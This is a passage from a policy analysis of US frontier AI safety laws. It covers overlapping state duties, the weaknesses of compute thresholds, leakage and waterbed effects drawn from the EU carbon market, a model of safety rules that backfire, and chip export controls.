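| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

The duty to publish a framework is mostly a duplicate. The New York and Illinois laws list the same ten topics in almost the same words, from the security of unreleased models to the handling of incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail", which might affect a developer with a vague framework. Otherwise, one document on one website should satisfy all three states. The duplication therefore adds little work for developers, but the public learns nothing new from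 the later laws.

California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). From January, New York's shorter deadline will be the binding one, and it could give a government up to 12 days' more warning. Illinois defines an incident in nearly the same way, so its report will add little to New York's. But New York's report goes to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which only has to consider passing it on to the attorney general. If that office ignored a serious report, the Illinois report would become useful, because the Illinois attorney general receives it directly and can sue.

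All three states also let members of the public report incidents, which can serve as a backup if the developer decides to keep quiet. For the same reason, the California and Illinois laws protect employees who report dangers.

The second and third enforcers are backups too. If California's attorney general is too busy to pursue a developer that has lied about its safety practices, New York's or Illinois's can. The larger penalty adds less, because a large frontier developer by definition has annual revenue of more than $500 million, and $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of that. A developer willing to pay $1 million to avoid a delay will probably pay $3 million.

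The Illinois audit is the clearest backup, and it matters when a developer breaks its own framework and does not tell anyone. It may also reinforce the laws in California and New York, though this is only an inference. The developer will probably use one framework everywhere and must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, so officials in those states could read about violations they would otherwise have missed.

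But these backups share several weaknesses. If the developer's own framework ignores a danger, the auditor and all three attorneys general may have nothing to enforce. The laws also share a compute threshold and much of their wording. Suppose thieves steal the hospital-hacking model but have not yet used it. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison indicates that California's definition also depends on actual harm. The developer could therefore hide the theft from all three states until someone got hurt, and a fourth state with the same definition would not help.

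New York's and Illinois's laws can back up a federal reporting rule without duplicating it. Each law allows the state to recognize an equivalent federal rule, and a developer that follows that rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty too. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law, so either government could penalize it. Illinois can recognize a federal rule only if the rule also comes with an equivalent audit. The two states have no such arrangement with each other, and Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law for them to recognize.

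### Would a federal copy be a duplicate?

Legal researcher Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act would not simply duplicate California's law, although the federal draft's transparency section copies parts of it almost word for word. The two laws would differ in what officials could do with the shared wording.

Under the draft, the Department of Commerce could write detailed regulations, including rules on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks. California's law gives the state no realistic way to demand a better framework. Bullock's example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which complied by describing its precautions briefly and in general terms. A federal minimum could fix the weakness that the three state laws share by improving the frameworks themselves. This would reduce the common-cause misses in the earlier arithmetic,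 which adding another state enforcer can't do.

Bullock made a similar argument about audits. The Illinois law does not explicitly authorize any agency to write rules for auditors, and developers choose and pay their own auditors. He expected auditors to compete for customers by being lenient, restrained only by the uncertain threat of a lawsuit. Federal officials could license auditors and revoke their licenses. They also have far more staff and experience with complex regulation than a state does, and Bullock thought they should start building AI expertise before an emergency forces them to act.

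New York is a partial exception because its new office can write regulations and may require more information after an incident. Bullock doubted, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial agency could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the Department of Commerce. This is plausible but untested, because the office's powers have not yet taken effect.

The federal draft's whistleblower section fails Bullock's own test because it would protect employees who report violations of federal law, and state laws, including California's, already protect them. Bullock wanted Congress to protect employees who report serious dangers that break no law. The Illinois law already does this for catastrophic risks, but a federal version would also protect employees in states without such a rule.

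His case also depends on federal officials using their powers. Bullock acknowledged that the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, had shown little public concern about AI safety, and that the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. He opposed the draft as written because it would displace too many state laws. If the Department of Commerce wrote weak rules or none, the supposedly duplicate state duties would be the only ones still working. Landau wanted backups for this situation, and it is a reason to ask, before calling any enforcer unnecessary, what that enforcer would do if the others failed.

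## Several rules triggered by one compute threshold

A second rule can serve as a backup only if it still applies when the first one fails. In the FRONTIER Act, the duties to publish safety information, report incidents and undergo audits, along with the government's emergency powers, apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. None of them applies to a model just below that threshold. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing.

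Suppose a government imposes four such duties, and each halves the expected harm from the models it covers. Suppose also that a fifth of all expected harm comes from models below the threshold. If harm starts at 100, a single duty leaves 60, made up of 20 from the small models and half of the 80 from the large ones. If the four duties acted independently, they would leave:

100 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 13

Because they share a threshold, they leave:

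20 + 80 × 0.5⁴ = 25

The duties weaken each other even though each works as intended on the models it covers. If one-fifth of the harm comes from models below the 10²⁶ compute threshold, further duties with the same trigger could never bring the harm below 20 out of an original 100. The one-fifth share is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

Something similar has happened in copyright law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about legal rules that rely on a poor stand-in for their real purpose, describes the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act set detailed rules for digital music recorders, including a royalty on each device, but its definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the player. It acknowledged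 that this would "effectively eviscerate" the law, since any recorder could avoid the rules if the music passed through a computer first.

### The numbers and what counts toward them

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities". Its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The three US state laws and the FRONTIER Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

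The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, adds together the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification by the developer. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve would exceed the threshold. The total excludes computation the model uses to answer questions. The EU Act's preamble also counts computation used to produce artificial training data.

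Few developers publish their compute totals, so the number of models above each threshold is an estimate. Around mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 public models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate was speculative.

The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

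### How training compute stops tracking capability

A compute threshold works only while dangerous abilities require a lot of training compute. Four developments weaken that link, and only the first has a widely used estimate.

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, slightly more than the EU threshold. The estimate covers general language performance in models up to 2023, so the rate for something like hacking could be quite different.

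Models trained with the same amount of computation can also differ in capability at any one time. Epoch AI tried to infer training computation from benchmark scores and checked the method on models whose true figures it knew. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some of that error is noise in the benchmarks, but it suggests that a threshold can easily place two equally capable models on opposite sides.

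The second development is that models use more computation when they run. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 work through a problem at length before they answer, which improves their results without adding to the training total, so Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate their training computation. A developer could release a model below the threshold and later make it more capable by letting it run longer on each task.

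Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. If a developer distills a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations into one trained with 4 × 10²⁵, the smaller model may inherit some of the larger one's abilities, but the US count does not include the larger one's training. The FRONTIER Act addresses this only when the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against a model. The order also covers any model later trained substantially on that model's outputs, but it would not cover a smaller model finished before the order.

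Fine-tuning can add a specialized skill with relatively little computation. The FRONTIER Act counts this computation toward a model's total, which closes one loophole, but the addition can push a model over the threshold only if its original total was already close. If a developer spends 10²⁴ operations teaching a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations to attack computer networks, the total rises by only 2 percent, however much better the model gets at hacking.

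DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, shows several of these effects at once. DeepSeek made it by further training an existing model, V3. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) counts R1 among the state-of-the-art models that Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with US export rules. Neither V3 nor R1 is among the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁵ FLOP, so one of the leading models of early 2025 would probably have fallen below both the EU threshold and the higher American one.

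The largest training runs now far exceed both thresholds. Epoch AI's median projection assumed growth of 4.6 times per year. If that rate has held since Grok-3's release in February 2025, the largest run today uses about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, some 70 times the US threshold. A company that can afford such a run could train a model just below 10²⁶ operations as a side project.

### A useful first filter, but a poor last one

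The case for compute thresholds is mainly practical. Ansari lists three advantages: large training runs need power and buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Developers also know how many operations a training run will use before it starts, but they may not know what the model can do until they have trained and tested it.

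A threshold also exempts many harmless projects. Epoch AI's database holds over 3,700 models, and in mid-2025 a 10²⁶ rule would have covered perhaps two of the publicly known ones. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* illustrates the tradeoff with a speed limit. A 55 mph limit is a crude substitute for "drive safely", because some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 40, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it.

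AI regulators mostly have to take a developer's word for how much compute it used. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check reported totals. Cloud companies' billing records would help, but they do not cover a developer's own data centers. In one test, software identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who are trying to hide their training. Counters built into chips might eventually solve the problem, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

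Disputes are most likely over models close to the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it below the US threshold. If that estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2, a typical error for estimates from benchmark scores, the model would be above it. OpenAI presumably knows the true figure, but an outsider could not have proved that the company owed any of the duties.

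Critics object to the premise of compute thresholds as well as their enforcement. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Gupta and Reddie argue that such rules miss dangerous systems that need little computation and burden large ones that pose no threat. Ukraine's military, for example, uses AI models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

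These military examples show that frontier laws leave out a good deal of dangerous AI, but they are weaker evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold in particular. The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many different tasks, so a targeting program would fall outside it at any threshold. R1 and Qwen-2.5 challenge the threshold more directly because they are general models that performed better than their training compute suggested. Still, their scores do not show that either could cause a catastrophe.

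Changing the threshold would fix one problem and worsen the other. As training budgets grow, more models with ordinary abilities cross it, which is a reason to raise it. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. But there is also a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities appear in smaller models as algorithms improve. The FRONTIER Act requires a new Commerce Department official to consider both trends at least every two years, but allows that official only to raise the threshold. If a model below 10²⁶ turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover models of that size.

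### Triggers based on capability or on the company

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes an alternative, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which would define a frontier model by its capabilities instead of a fixed amount of computation. The bill would give the federal government access to test such models, but not the power to require its approval before release.

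A capability trigger comes closer to the actual worry than a compute threshold does, and better algorithms or longer reasoning would not undermine it. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies, and testing is one of the main things the rule is supposed to bring about. A developer that does not look for hacking skills can truthfully report that it has found none. Capability triggers therefore work best alongside a simple rule about who must test.

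Another option is to regulate companies based on their spending. Large developers are easier to identify than dangerous models, and their accounts show roughly what they spend. A company that finds better algorithms would still be covered unless it also cut its budget. Some risks also affect the whole company, such as weak security, which can expose every model it owns.

The FRONTIER Act has a version of this in its three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid a tier by splitting a business in two.

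| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO for ongoing assessment |

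The spending test covers developers with modest sales, such as a well-funded laboratory that has barely started selling anything. Such a laboratory could avoid the heavier duties under the state laws because its revenue is too low.

All the tiers still depend on the compute threshold, because a company enters one only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The large and very large tiers also have revenue and spending thresholds, and a company that misses any one of a tier's three thresholds is outside that tier.

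A rule could instead apply when any one condition is met. Suppose that a compute test would catch 70 percent of dangerous models and a company test 80 percent, and that their misses are unrelated. A rule that applies only when a model meets both tests would catch 56 percent of dangerous models, and one that applies when it meets either test would catch 94 percent. The broader rule would also cover more harmless models, so it makes most sense for duties that take little work, such as incident reporting.

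Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute falls below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission has to notice such a model before it can designate it.

### One model under five triggers

Suppose a very large developer trains the hospital-hacking model partly on the outputs of one of its bigger models. Training takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations and later reinforcement learning adds another 10²⁵, for a total of 5 × 10²⁵. The table shows what would happen under each trigger, both for this developer and for a start-up with little revenue that trained the same model and had never trained a larger one. "Full duties" means all the duties in the FRONTIER Act, including the framework, incident reports, audits, IVO and emergency orders.

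| Trigger | Very large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations, as in the FRONTIER Act | No duties for this model | No duties |
| 10²⁵ operations, as in the EU | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports | The same |
| Dangerous capability | Full duties once tests reveal the hacking skill | The same |
| Company size alone | Full duties from the start | No duties |
| Any one of 10²⁶, capability or company size | Full duties from the start | Full duties once tests reveal the hacking skill |

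The developer in the first row is in the FRONTIER Act's top tier and already has a framework, an auditor and an IVO. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the incident reports and emergency orders also concern only those models. An IVO employee might come across the smaller model and raise the alarm, but the bill does not require anyone to assess it. An emergency order would cover the smaller model only if the Secretary had issued one against the bigger model before the developer made the smaller one.

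The July bill would have made it hard for states to fill this gap, because it barred them from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers for any AI model, including those below the 10²⁶ threshold. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version does not override stronger state laws.

Ordinary tort law would apply in every row, because it has no compute threshold. Liability is therefore a better backup to these duties than another duty with the same trigger. But it might do little to deter the start-up, which could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe.

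## Gains in one place that are lost in another

When a safety rule applies only above a compute threshold, a developer can escape it by moving dangerous work to a model just below the threshold, and the danger remains. This is an example of leakage, in which a harmful activity moves to actors or places that a rule does not reach. Leakage is worse than a plain gap in coverage because the rule itself increases harm where it does not apply, sometimes by more than it reduces harm elsewhere. Economists have studied the problem closely in Europe's carbon market.

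### Two ways to lose a cut in emissions

The European Union's Emissions Trading System covers power stations, heavy industry and flights within Europe, across 30 countries. It caps emissions and lets companies trade permits or save unused ones for later. Many of these countries also have their own climate policies, such as coal phase-outs or taxes on flying. In *Overlapping Climate Policies*, Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019) asked how much such a national policy reduces emissions across the whole system.

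Suppose the Netherlands puts an extra charge on its power stations. They generate less electricity, and German stations burn more coal to fill the gap. The share of the Dutch cut that reappears in this way, at an unchanged permit price, is the leakage rate, L. If the demand for permits still falls overall, permits get cheaper, and a steelworks in Poland may decide to buy some instead of cutting its own emissions. This is the waterbed effect, and W is the share of the remaining cut that it cancels. Perino and colleagues combine the two:

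system-wide change = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × local change

Take a country that cuts its own emissions by 10 million tons:

- With L = 0.6 and W = 0.5, other countries emit 6 million tons more, which leaves a cut of 4 million. Cheaper permits bring back half of that, so total emissions fall by 2 million.
- With L = 1.2 and W = 0.5, dirtier foreign plants emit 12 million tons more, so the demand for permits rises by 2 million. Permits get more expensive, other companies cut back by 1 million, and total emissions rise by 1 million.
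- With W = 1, total emissions do not change, whatever L is.

A national policy therefore has no effect on the climate when W is 1, and it backfires when L is above 1 and W is below 1. A fixed cap gives W = 1 because another company can use any permit that one company leaves unused. A simple carbon tax gives W = 0 because there are no permits to free up.

### Why some policies leak more than others

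Leakage depends heavily on whether a policy holds back the supply of a dirty product or the demand for it. Closing a coal plant reduces supply, which raises the price of electricity and encourages foreign plants to produce more. For a policy that directly cuts output, Perino and colleagues derive this formula:

L = k × m ÷ (m + d/s)

Here k is how dirty foreign production is relative to domestic production, and m is the foreign producers' market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy d percent less and foreign producers make s percent more. If foreign plants are equally dirty (k = 1), have 20 percent of the market (m = 0.2) and respond strongly to price (s = 5), while customers respond weakly (d = 0.5), then L = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.67. If the foreign plants are twice as dirty (k = 2), L doubles to 1.33 and the policy backfires.

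A carbon charge pushes fewer emissions abroad than a forced closure does if domestic plants can respond by cleaning up, because they then lose less business for each ton they cut.

Subsidies for wind and solar power, by contrast, make electricity cheaper, so fossil plants on both sides of the border produce less. Leakage is then negative, meaning that emissions also fall abroad.

### How the 2018 reform changed the waterbed effect

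Until 2018 the European cap was fixed, so W was 1. A reform that year made the cap shrink when companies hold many unused permits. If the surplus exceeds 833 million permits at the end of a year, the EU auctions fewer permits in the following period and puts the difference in a reserve. Since 2023 it has permanently canceled any permits in the reserve above a certain limit. A country that cuts its emissions adds to the surplus, and the EU eventually cancels part of that addition.

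The size of the effect depends on the year of the cut. Under the 2018 rules, the EU withholds 12 percent of the surplus each year from about 2023 on. If a power company saves a permit in 2025 and the surplus stays above 833 million until 2030, five rounds of withholding leave 0.88⁵, or 0.53, of that permit in the market, so W is 0.53 for a cut made in 2025. Perino and colleagues put W at 0.21 for 2020, when the EU withheld a larger share, and at 1 again from 2030.

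The 2030 date is an assumption, and other researchers have placed the end of the withholding anywhere from 2022 to 2048. The calculation also ignores changes in the permit price, which matter when a government announces a policy long before it takes effect. If companies expect a coal phase-out to make permits cheap in the 2040s, they have less reason to save permits now. The surplus then shrinks, the EU cancels fewer permits, and W can exceed 1.

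With W at 0.21, Perino and colleagues' estimates for 2020 are:

| National policy | Leakage (L) | Fall in total emissions per ton cut at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch minimum carbon price for electricity | 0.85 | 0.12 tons |
| German coal phase-out | 0.55 | 0.36 tons |
| Dutch flight tax | 0.50 | 0.40 tons |
| Spanish support for renewables | −0.12 | 0.88 tons |
| German support for renewables | −0.50 | 1.19 tons |

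These figures are rough, and the leakage rates come from different kinds of evidence. The figure for the Dutch minimum price comes from a simulation in which the policy cut Dutch emissions by 26 million tons in 2030 but European emissions by only 4 million. The flight tax figure comes from passenger numbers. The Netherlands introduced the tax in 2008 and dropped it after a year. While it was in force, Amsterdam's airport lost nearly two million passengers, and about a million more Dutch travelers flew from airports abroad. The renewables figures are statistical estimates based on data from electricity markets.

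Britain's carbon price support is the best-known policy of this kind. It began in 2013 and added £18 per ton to what British power stations paid for European permits, and many of them switched from coal to gas. Perino and colleagues give no leakage rate but expect it to be lower than the Dutch policy's, because Britain's cables can import only a limited amount of electricity. Guo and Newbery (2023), in *The Cost of Carbon Leakage*, later estimated that extra emissions in France and the Netherlands undid about 16 percent of the British cut between 2015 and 2020.

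This counts only leakage, because Guo and Newbery assume that the European market worked like a carbon tax, with no waterbed effect. Combining their L of 0.16 with a W of 0.21 suggests that a British cut of 10 million tons in 2020 reduced European emissions by about 6.6 million. Under the fixed cap before 2018, the same cut would not have reduced total European emissions. But some of the early cuts probably did reduce them eventually, because the EU could later withdraw permits that companies had saved before the reform. Britain left the European market at the end of 2020.

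### How renewable power can help the dirtiest plants

Germany's support for renewable power does best in the table, but the same policy looked much worse under a fixed cap. *Green Serves the Dirtiest* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2009) showed that adding a quota for renewable electricity to a power sector with a fixed cap on emissions increases output from the most polluting plants.

The quota reduces demand for electricity from all fossil plants, so they need fewer permits and the permit price falls. Plants that need the most permits per unit of electricity save the most. Suppose a plant burning lignite, a soft brown coal, emits 1 ton per unit and a gas plant emits 0.4 tons. If the permit price drops from €20 to €8 per ton, the lignite plant saves €12 per unit and the gas plant saves only €4.80. Lignite then takes business from gas. Total fossil output falls, but average emissions per unit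 of that output rise until total emissions are back at the cap.

Böhringer and Rosendahl estimated the effect with a simulation of the German electricity market. A cap 25 percent below normal emissions reduced lignite output by 41 percent. When they also raised the share of renewables from 13 to 23 percent, lignite output was 17 percent higher than under the cap alone, while gas output almost halved. The permit price fell from €20 to €8, and the cost of meeting the same cap doubled from €1.1 billion to €2.2 billion.

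The simulated cap covers only the German power sector. The real one covers many industries and countries, so the freed permits could go to a cement works instead of a lignite plant. Böhringer and Rosendahl think lignite would still benefit in most realistic cases. They accept that governments may want renewables for other reasons, such as energy security, and present the extra cost as the price of those aims. Their argument does not apply in the same way after 2018, because a cap that shrinks when demand falls preserves part of the cut in emissions. German support for renewables therefore went from having no effect on total emissions to reducing them by more than it reduced emissions in Germany, even if the support itself did not change.

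### State car standards inside a national average

Something much like a waterbed effect can occur without permits. *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) examined limits on greenhouse gases per mile that 14 American states had adopted for new cars. Carmakers had to reduce emissions per mile by 30 percent by 2016, according to *Impacts of State-Level Limits on Greenhouse Gases per Mile*, a summary of the same research. They also had to meet a federal fuel economy standard, which applied to each company's average across all the cars it sold nationwide.

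The offset arises because the federal standard limits a carmaker's average emissions across all the cars it sells. Suppose the standard allows an average of 300 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and a carmaker sells half its cars in the 14 states. If those states require 250 grams, the company can sell cars that emit 350 grams everywhere else and still average 300. The state limits then change only where the cleaner cars are sold. The offset need not be complete, because a carmaker that already does better than the federal standard has no use for this slack.

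Goulder and colleagues simulated the car market over several years. In their 2009 working version, increases elsewhere offset 70 to 80 percent of the reduction from new cars in the adopting states. In the 2012 article, emissions rose from both new cars in the other states and used cars, and counting these increases roughly doubled the cost per ton avoided. These results come from a model, but the incentive behind them follows from how the federal standard worked.

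Goulder and Stavins argued that a federal price on emissions would avoid the problem. If every gram costs the carmaker money, selling clean cars in California does not entitle it to sell dirtier ones in Texas.

### Does AI policy have a waterbed effect?

AI safety law has no close counterpart to a full waterbed effect. It has no tradable permits, so one developer's safer models do not entitle another developer to make its models more dangerous. The frontier laws also do not average across a developer's models, so a developer cannot offset one unsafe model with nine safe ones. A state that makes one developer's models safer can therefore expect to keep that gain, unless leakage undoes it.

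A scarce resource could act partly like a fixed cap. Perino and colleagues compare such a cap to a fixed stock of fossil fuel that the world will eventually use up, since whatever one country leaves in the ground another will burn. Advanced chips are similar in the short run. If factories are already working at full capacity and a safety rule leads one developer to cancel an order, the chips will go to someone else. Over several years, manufacturers could respond by building less capacity, so other buyers would offset less of the cut. The analogy applies to computing power but not to risk, because the new owner might use the chips for something less dangerous, such as weather forecasting.

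The US limit on chip exports to China could have a similar effect among Chinese buyers. If an exporter has reached that limit, refusing one Chinese buyer lets it supply another.

A developer's safety staff may be the most practical case. If a new law requires long reports on biological weapons and the company hires nobody to write them, its existing staff may have less time for preventing cyberattacks. All three examples are reasoning by analogy, and nobody has measured a W for any of them.

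Leakage is a more serious concern because it can happen without a cap. The formula for L suggests that leakage in AI is most likely where customers will not do without a product, where rivals outside the rule can expand quickly, and where those rivals are less careful. Suppose a rule leads a careful developer to withdraw a product from 100 hospitals, and 67 of them switch to a product that carries twice the risk. If each hospital originally carried one unit of risk, the total rises from 100 to 134, and the rule has backfired. If the developer had been able to fix its product and keep its customers, no hospitals would have switched. Rules that a company can meet by making its product safer should therefore cause less leakage than rules that drive the product off the market.

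Policies that reduce demand may work better, as they do in electricity. If a government paid for a safe alternative that hospitals preferred, both the careful developer and its careless rival would lose customers.

### A safety rule that makes a product less safe

Safety can also be lost between two companies that work on the same product. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modeled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist sees the result and can add more. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product.

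For a worked example, suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 1 unit costs 1 and adding 2 units costs 4. If the developer contributes x and the specialist y, their payoffs are:

developer: 2(x + y) − x²

specialist: 2(x + y) − y²

With no rule, each company adds 1 unit of safety, because adding more would cost it more than the 2 per unit it would earn. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each company makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

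Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 1.8. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer stop investing and leave the specialist to reach 1.8 alone. This raises the developer's earnings from 3 to 3.6. The specialist spends 1.8² = 3.24 to earn 3.6, which leaves it 0.36. That is better than quitting, so the specialist complies, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

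The model's formulas give these results for different rules:

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 from the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.2 from the specialist | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.1 from the developer | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.2 |
| 1.1 from the developer, 2.2 from the specialist | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

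In this example, a minimum for the specialist reduces safety only if it is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by investing as before. At 2 or above, the developer invests just enough to keep the specialist from quitting, so the specialist earns nothing, but the product is at least as safe as it would be without a rule.

Both companies earn more in the last row than with no rule, but a voluntary agreement would fail because the specialist moves last. Once the developer has invested 1.1, the specialist earns 3.2 by adding only 1 unit and 3.19 by adding the promised 1.1. The specialist would therefore break the agreement, leaving the developer with 2.99, slightly less than it earns with no agreement. A rule that binds both companies would prevent this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

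The example also shows that a rule that seems redundant can matter when combined with another. Suppose the regulator keeps the minimum of 1.8 for the specialist and requires the developer to contribute at least 0.8. On its own, the second rule would change nothing, because the developer would contribute 1 anyway. But when both rules apply, the second stops the developer from cutting its contribution to zero. The developer would earn 2.96 by contributing 0.8 and 3 by contributing 1, so it goes back to 1 and final safety returns to 2. Repealing the developer's rule because it seems redundant would therefore make the product less safe.

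Laufer and colleagues proved that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some minimum safety standard for the specialist alone will backfire. In their full model, the companies bargain over the division after they learn the rule, and some rules still backfired in simulations using several standard theories of bargaining. Some also backfired in simulations where the companies invested in performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a rule for specialists alone made the products less safe in two of the three fields.

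All of this is theory, and real markets differ from the model in ways that affect the conclusion:

- **Customers pay for safety.** In the model, revenue rises with every unit. Hospitals may well pay for software that makes fewer errors, but the victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly be people who never bought anything from the developer. If customers pay little for some kind of safety, companies provide little of it voluntarily, and almost any minimum will exceed what they were doing. The rule then has little to spoil.
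- **The specialist can replace the developer's work.** A specialist can add filters and test a product for its own field. It can't stop thieves from stealing the original model from the developer's computers. For that kind of safety, the developer has nobody to leave the work to.
- **There is one developer.** A specialist that earns only 0.36 would look for a developer that offers a safer model. Competition should therefore limit the backfiring, though less so if only a few developers can supply a good enough model.
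- **Everyone can measure safety.** The companies and the regulator all know exactly how safe the product is, and the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly. In practice, a specialist might meet a weak requirement on paper, which could leave the product even less safe than the model predicts.
- **The specialist cannot make the product less safe.** It can only add to what the developer did. In reality, further training can weaken a model's safeguards, which is a reason to regulate specialists that the model leaves out.

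The backfiring result therefore applies best to ordinary product safety, where customers notice quality and either company can improve it, and less well to catastrophic risk. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois place duties on developers, so they do not create the arrangement that backfires in the model. That arrangement could arise if Congress displaced those laws and left only rules for particular uses of AI, such as medicine or hiring.

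## Export controls beside domestic safety rules

Leakage can also cross national borders. An Illinois auditor can inspect an American developer's records, but an attacker can instead use a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Export controls on chips are the main US policy affecting such models, though only indirectly, by making them harder to train.

Export controls are meant to keep American developers ahead of China, so they can conflict with safety rules that slow those developers down. A government that cares most about staying ahead will be tempted to drop any safety rule that delays development.

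The aim of the controls has also shifted. Gupta and Reddie write that the first major chip controls, in October 2022, were meant to slow China's military modernization. By December 2025, the Trump administration was allowing H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that the debate drifted toward industrial competitiveness because there was no settled definition of the harm the controls should prevent.

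### Does a lead over China buy safety?

The argument that chip controls reinforce domestic safety rules has four steps:

1. Chip controls slow Chinese developers.
2. The American lead therefore grows.
3. With a larger lead, American regulators can demand more.
4. Developers spend the extra time on safety and not on speed.

Suppose a safety rule would delay every new American model by four months. If American developers are three months ahead of their Chinese rivals, the rule would put them a month behind, and Congress would probably reject it. If chip controls extend the lead to six months, the same rule would leave them two months ahead and have a better chance of passing. But the argument depends on all four steps, and if each had a 70 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be 24 percent.

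**Chip controls slow Chinese developers.** Chinese companies seem to be short of good chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that Chinese production capacity is limited. Huawei tries to compensate by linking many chips together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which would equal roughly 2,000 Nvidia chips if the four-to-one ratio applies to them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls have so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though this is a journalist's assessment rather than a measurement.

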